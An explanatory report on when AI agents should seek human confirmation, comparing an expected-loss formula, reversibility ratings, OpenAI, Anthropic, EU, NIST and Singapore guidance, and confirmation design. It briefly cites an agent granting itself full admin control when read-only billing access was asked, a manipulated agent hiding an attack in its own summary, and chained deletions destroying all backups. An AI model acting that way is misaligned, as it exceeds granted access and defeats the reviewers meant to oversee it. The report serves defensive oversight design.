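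|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $50 | $50 | $1 | 0.6 | 1 in 30 | Keep the cap, don't ask |
| Email an ordinary reply to the address on the order | $5 | $1 | 0.6 | 1 in 3 | Don't ask |
| Email an attachment, or write to an unknown address | $50,000 | $1 | 0.6 | 1 in 30,000 | Ask |
| Change a supplier's bank details | $5,400 | $10 | 0.9 | 1 in 490 | Ask, and call the supplier |
| Fetch a page from an unlisted website | $50,000 | $1 | 0.05 | 1 in 2,500 | Block |

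The refund needs no confirmation unless the agent gets more than one in 30 wrong. But refund errors may come all at once, as when a faulty update makes every order look like a lost parcel. The daily cap limits the loss to $1,000 a day, but the bookkeeper now checks refunds only on Fridays. Checking every day would add six checks a week at $3 each, or $18 a week. It would shorten a run of bad refunds by about three days on average, saving about $3,000. Daily checks are therefore worthwhile if such a fault occurs more than about once every three years.

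Whether an email needs the owner's confirmation should depend on how the agent is using the email tool. Ordinary code can check the address and look for an attachment, so the owner sees only the exceptions. That check would miss a reply that reveals something private in its text, so the shop could also have an automated reviewer read the ordinary replies. This costs too little to need much justification.

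Changes to bank details are rare, and fraudsters target them, so one in 490 is a low threshold. Confirmation costs more here because the owner has to phone the supplier on a number the shop already has. The assumed catch rate is also higher because the owner checks with the supplier instead of judging the request by its appearance.

The formula compares confirmation only with doing nothing, so a company should also price technical limits. For web pages, the formula seems to favour confirmation because a leak could be so expensive. But confirming 200 page fetches a day would cost $200, and the owner would still miss 95% of the bad requests in a stream of long addresses. Limiting the agent to known suppliers' and couriers' sites would take perhaps an hour and stop requests to any unknown server.

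### Is reversibility enough by itself?

Rating actions by reversibility alone gives the wrong answer in three kinds of case.

Waghmare and Sufi's rating needs a judgment of severity beside it, as they intend. They would rate an email telling a customer that a parcel has left as R4, because it is irreversible even if the sender could later delete the stored message. On that rating alone, an agent should never send the email without approval. But a shop that sent 200 of these emails a day would spend an hour and 40 minutes approving them, at 30 seconds each, to prevent mistakes that cost about $5.

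Reversing an agent's action doesn't always reverse the harm it caused. Suppose an agent changes a hospital's network setting and disconnects the patient records for half an hour. A technician can restore the setting exactly with one command, but that won't undo any harm to a patient whose doctor couldn't see an allergy warning during the outage.

Reversibility Classes would probably classify this case as R3, because R3 includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 therefore combines actions that are hard to recover from with actions that belong to certain categories. In effect, the scale already includes some judgment of severity.

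Steps that are each restorable can also add up to a permanent loss. Suppose a company keeps a live database, a nightly backup and an off-site copy, and asks an agent to cut storage costs. The agent deletes the off-site copy and then the nightly backup, either of which the company could recreate from the live database. Then it replaces the old records in the live database with a summary. If the list of ratings was made while the backups existed, this step also counts as restorable, even though no copy of the old records remains.

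The harness should therefore rate each action in light of what earlier actions have already changed. In this case, it should require confirmation before the agent deletes the last backup, because nothing can be restored after that. It should also keep a running total of money spent, for the same reason.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Waghmare and Sufi recommend

OpenAI advises companies to require "an independent check" before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Taken literally, this covers almost everything the shop's agent does. The check can be a person's approval or a stronger policy decision, such as a payment system enforcing a threshold, and OpenAI expects well-chosen thresholds to let routine work continue. It wants companies to define an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path for each kind of consequential action.

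This fits the formula fairly well, because a cap lowers *L* and anything above the cap requires approval. OpenAI doesn't say where to set the threshold, and it gives no figures for how well any of these checks work.

Anthropic's Claude Code uses automated review by default, with a classifier aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. For those, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own absolute bans, which hold even if an employee asks for the action. Such bans suit actions that could cause losses too severe to accept, even if the average outcome is good.

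In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published tests cover Claude Code, so they don't show how many harmful emails or calendar changes the reviewer would stop. A high number of blocked actions is also weak evidence that the reviewer works well. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence of useful work, but some of those denials may have been false alarms, which belong under *c*.

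Waghmare and Sufi base approval requirements on an action's reversibility class, though a person can still authorise an R4 action. Their released software requests approval for R2 to R4 actions and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the application's own rules.

In their replay, this policy with the session guard paused all 29 identifiable attack actions, but a reviewer can still approve a paused action. Reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would have stopped about four of the 29, and reviewers who performed like Yan's would have stopped about 17.

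### Official requirements

#### The European Union

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act apply only to systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, so they probably wouldn't cover the shop's agent. The European Commission's online edition, *Article 14*, marks recent amendments to the Act and shows none to this article.

The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

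Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The power to "override or reverse" an irreversible action is useful only before the action runs. That is a good argument for requiring confirmation, but the article doesn't state it explicitly, and a provider could argue that close monitoring is enough.

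These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

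*Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the Act's duty on awareness of automation bias hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't properly address design and context as causes of the bias. The experience of Anthropic's testers supports the second point. Telling them about automation bias might have helped a little, but the task was designed so that they approved one command after another.

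#### The United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no finished guidance on when an agent must ask for confirmation. It is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026, still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses. (The project had "AI" in its name until a September executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead.) In a January plan, NIST (2026) put the volume on agents last of five and expected to finish the series in 2027.

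A separate NIST programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began in 2026 by promising research and guidelines and asking the public for input. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the replies to one of its requests and sets no requirements. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that existing security practices need adapting, and they asked the government for guidance on how to adapt them.

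#### Singapore

The most specific official text is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance, not law. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) last updated it in June. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median), and limits that users set, such as a maximum purchase.

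IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, much like *p* and *L*, and counts reversibility as one of several factors in impact. To check whether reviewers are still effective, it also tells organisations to track how often they reject or change an action and how fast they respond, though these are only indirect signs of *d*.

A company can measure *d* directly by planting harmless test requests, as Anthropic did, but a small company will get only a rough estimate. If its reviewer stops 12 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could be from 36% to 81%. With the earlier values of *p* and *c*, the break-even loss would be between about $1,200 and $2,800, which is precise enough for many decisions.

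The framework includes examples from companies, some of which show how hard it is to assign the ratings. Dayos, which automates office software, scores each type of IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

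Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible, so they fall in the first group. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, changing it back won't erase what the impostor has read. Dayos audits only a sample of these actions, and does so afterwards, when it may be too late.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. Approval for edits expires with the session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent. By the formula, it should be the other way round, since a bad edit is usually easier to undo than a bad command. CodeBuddy limits the problem by asking again when a familiar command looks suspicious.

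At the data company Terminal 3, the head of human resources approves the agent's limits before each monthly payroll: which records it may read, how much it may pay in expenses and the maximum total transfer. Special hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. One careful decision a month replaces repeated confirmation prompts, though an error within the limits would still go through.

#### The same four actions

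The table shows how these policies, read literally, would treat the shop's agent.

| Action | By expected loss | OpenAI | Waghmare and Sufi | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $50 | Cap only | Independent check, which could be the cap | Ask, or stay within a budget | Person approves |
| Ordinary email | No confirmation | Independent check | Never alone | Person approves |
| Change bank details, with the old ones saved | Person approves | Independent check | Act, then notify | Person approves |
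| Fetch a page from an unlisted site after reading customer data | Block | Block | Never alone | Person approves if it is outside the agent's normal work |

The third row is the most worrying. If the accounts program keeps the old details and the shop can restore them, the change meets the definition of R1, so the agent may make it without asking. Yet a phone call is more valuable here than for any of the shop's other routine tasks.

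### What a useful confirmation shows

A better request raises *d* without adding prompts. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. IMDA asks for short, clear requests that state the risk, without long logs or raw data.

For the bank details, a poor request would read "Allow the accounts tool to update a supplier?" A useful one might read:

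> Change Harlow Packaging's bank account from the one ending 4471 to the one ending 9026. The request came by email today from an address not in the supplier file. The next payment, $2,000, leaves on Friday at 10 a.m., and the bank may be unable to get it back. Before approving, call Harlow on the number in the supplier file.

This gives the owner the old and new values, the source of the request, the amount at stake, the deadline and a way to check. The way to check matters most because a well-made fraudulent email looks just like a real one.

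The confirmation request should also show how the action differs from what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, a user wanted read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A person who saw only the role's name might have approved it. Showing "read billing data" next to "control everything in this account" would have made the mismatch obvious.

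Ordinary software should fill in the facts from the bank, the database or the supplier file. If the agent writes its own summary, it will repeat any mistake it has made, and it may hide an attack if it has been manipulated. Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, which should help people who can't read them, but an explanation from the same model that wrote the command isn't independent evidence. IMDA suggests adding a confidence score, which has the same weakness if the agent supplies it. IMDA also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not explain what the model did.

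For scripts, a list of effects from a trial run is better than a description. Caper's results suggest that such a list greatly helps an automated reviewer. It would probably help people too, though nobody has tested that.

An approval must also apply to exactly one action. The harness should tie the approval to the final form of the call, after any software has changed the text, and block any other call made under it. The approval should expire soon and work only once, so that an agent restored from a saved state can't reuse it.

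Confirmation sometimes works better with more options than "yes" and "no". IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before approving it, and asking for a written reason before a high-risk decision. Typing a reason takes longer than clicking, which raises *c*, but it also makes it harder to click through by habit. Requiring a reason is reasonable for a few decisions a week but too burdensome for a hundred a day.

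IMDA recommends refusing an action if nobody answers the confirmation request. That works for a payment, which can usually wait. But refusing to restart a stopped cooling pump can be dangerous, so engineers have to decide in advance what should happen when nobody answers.
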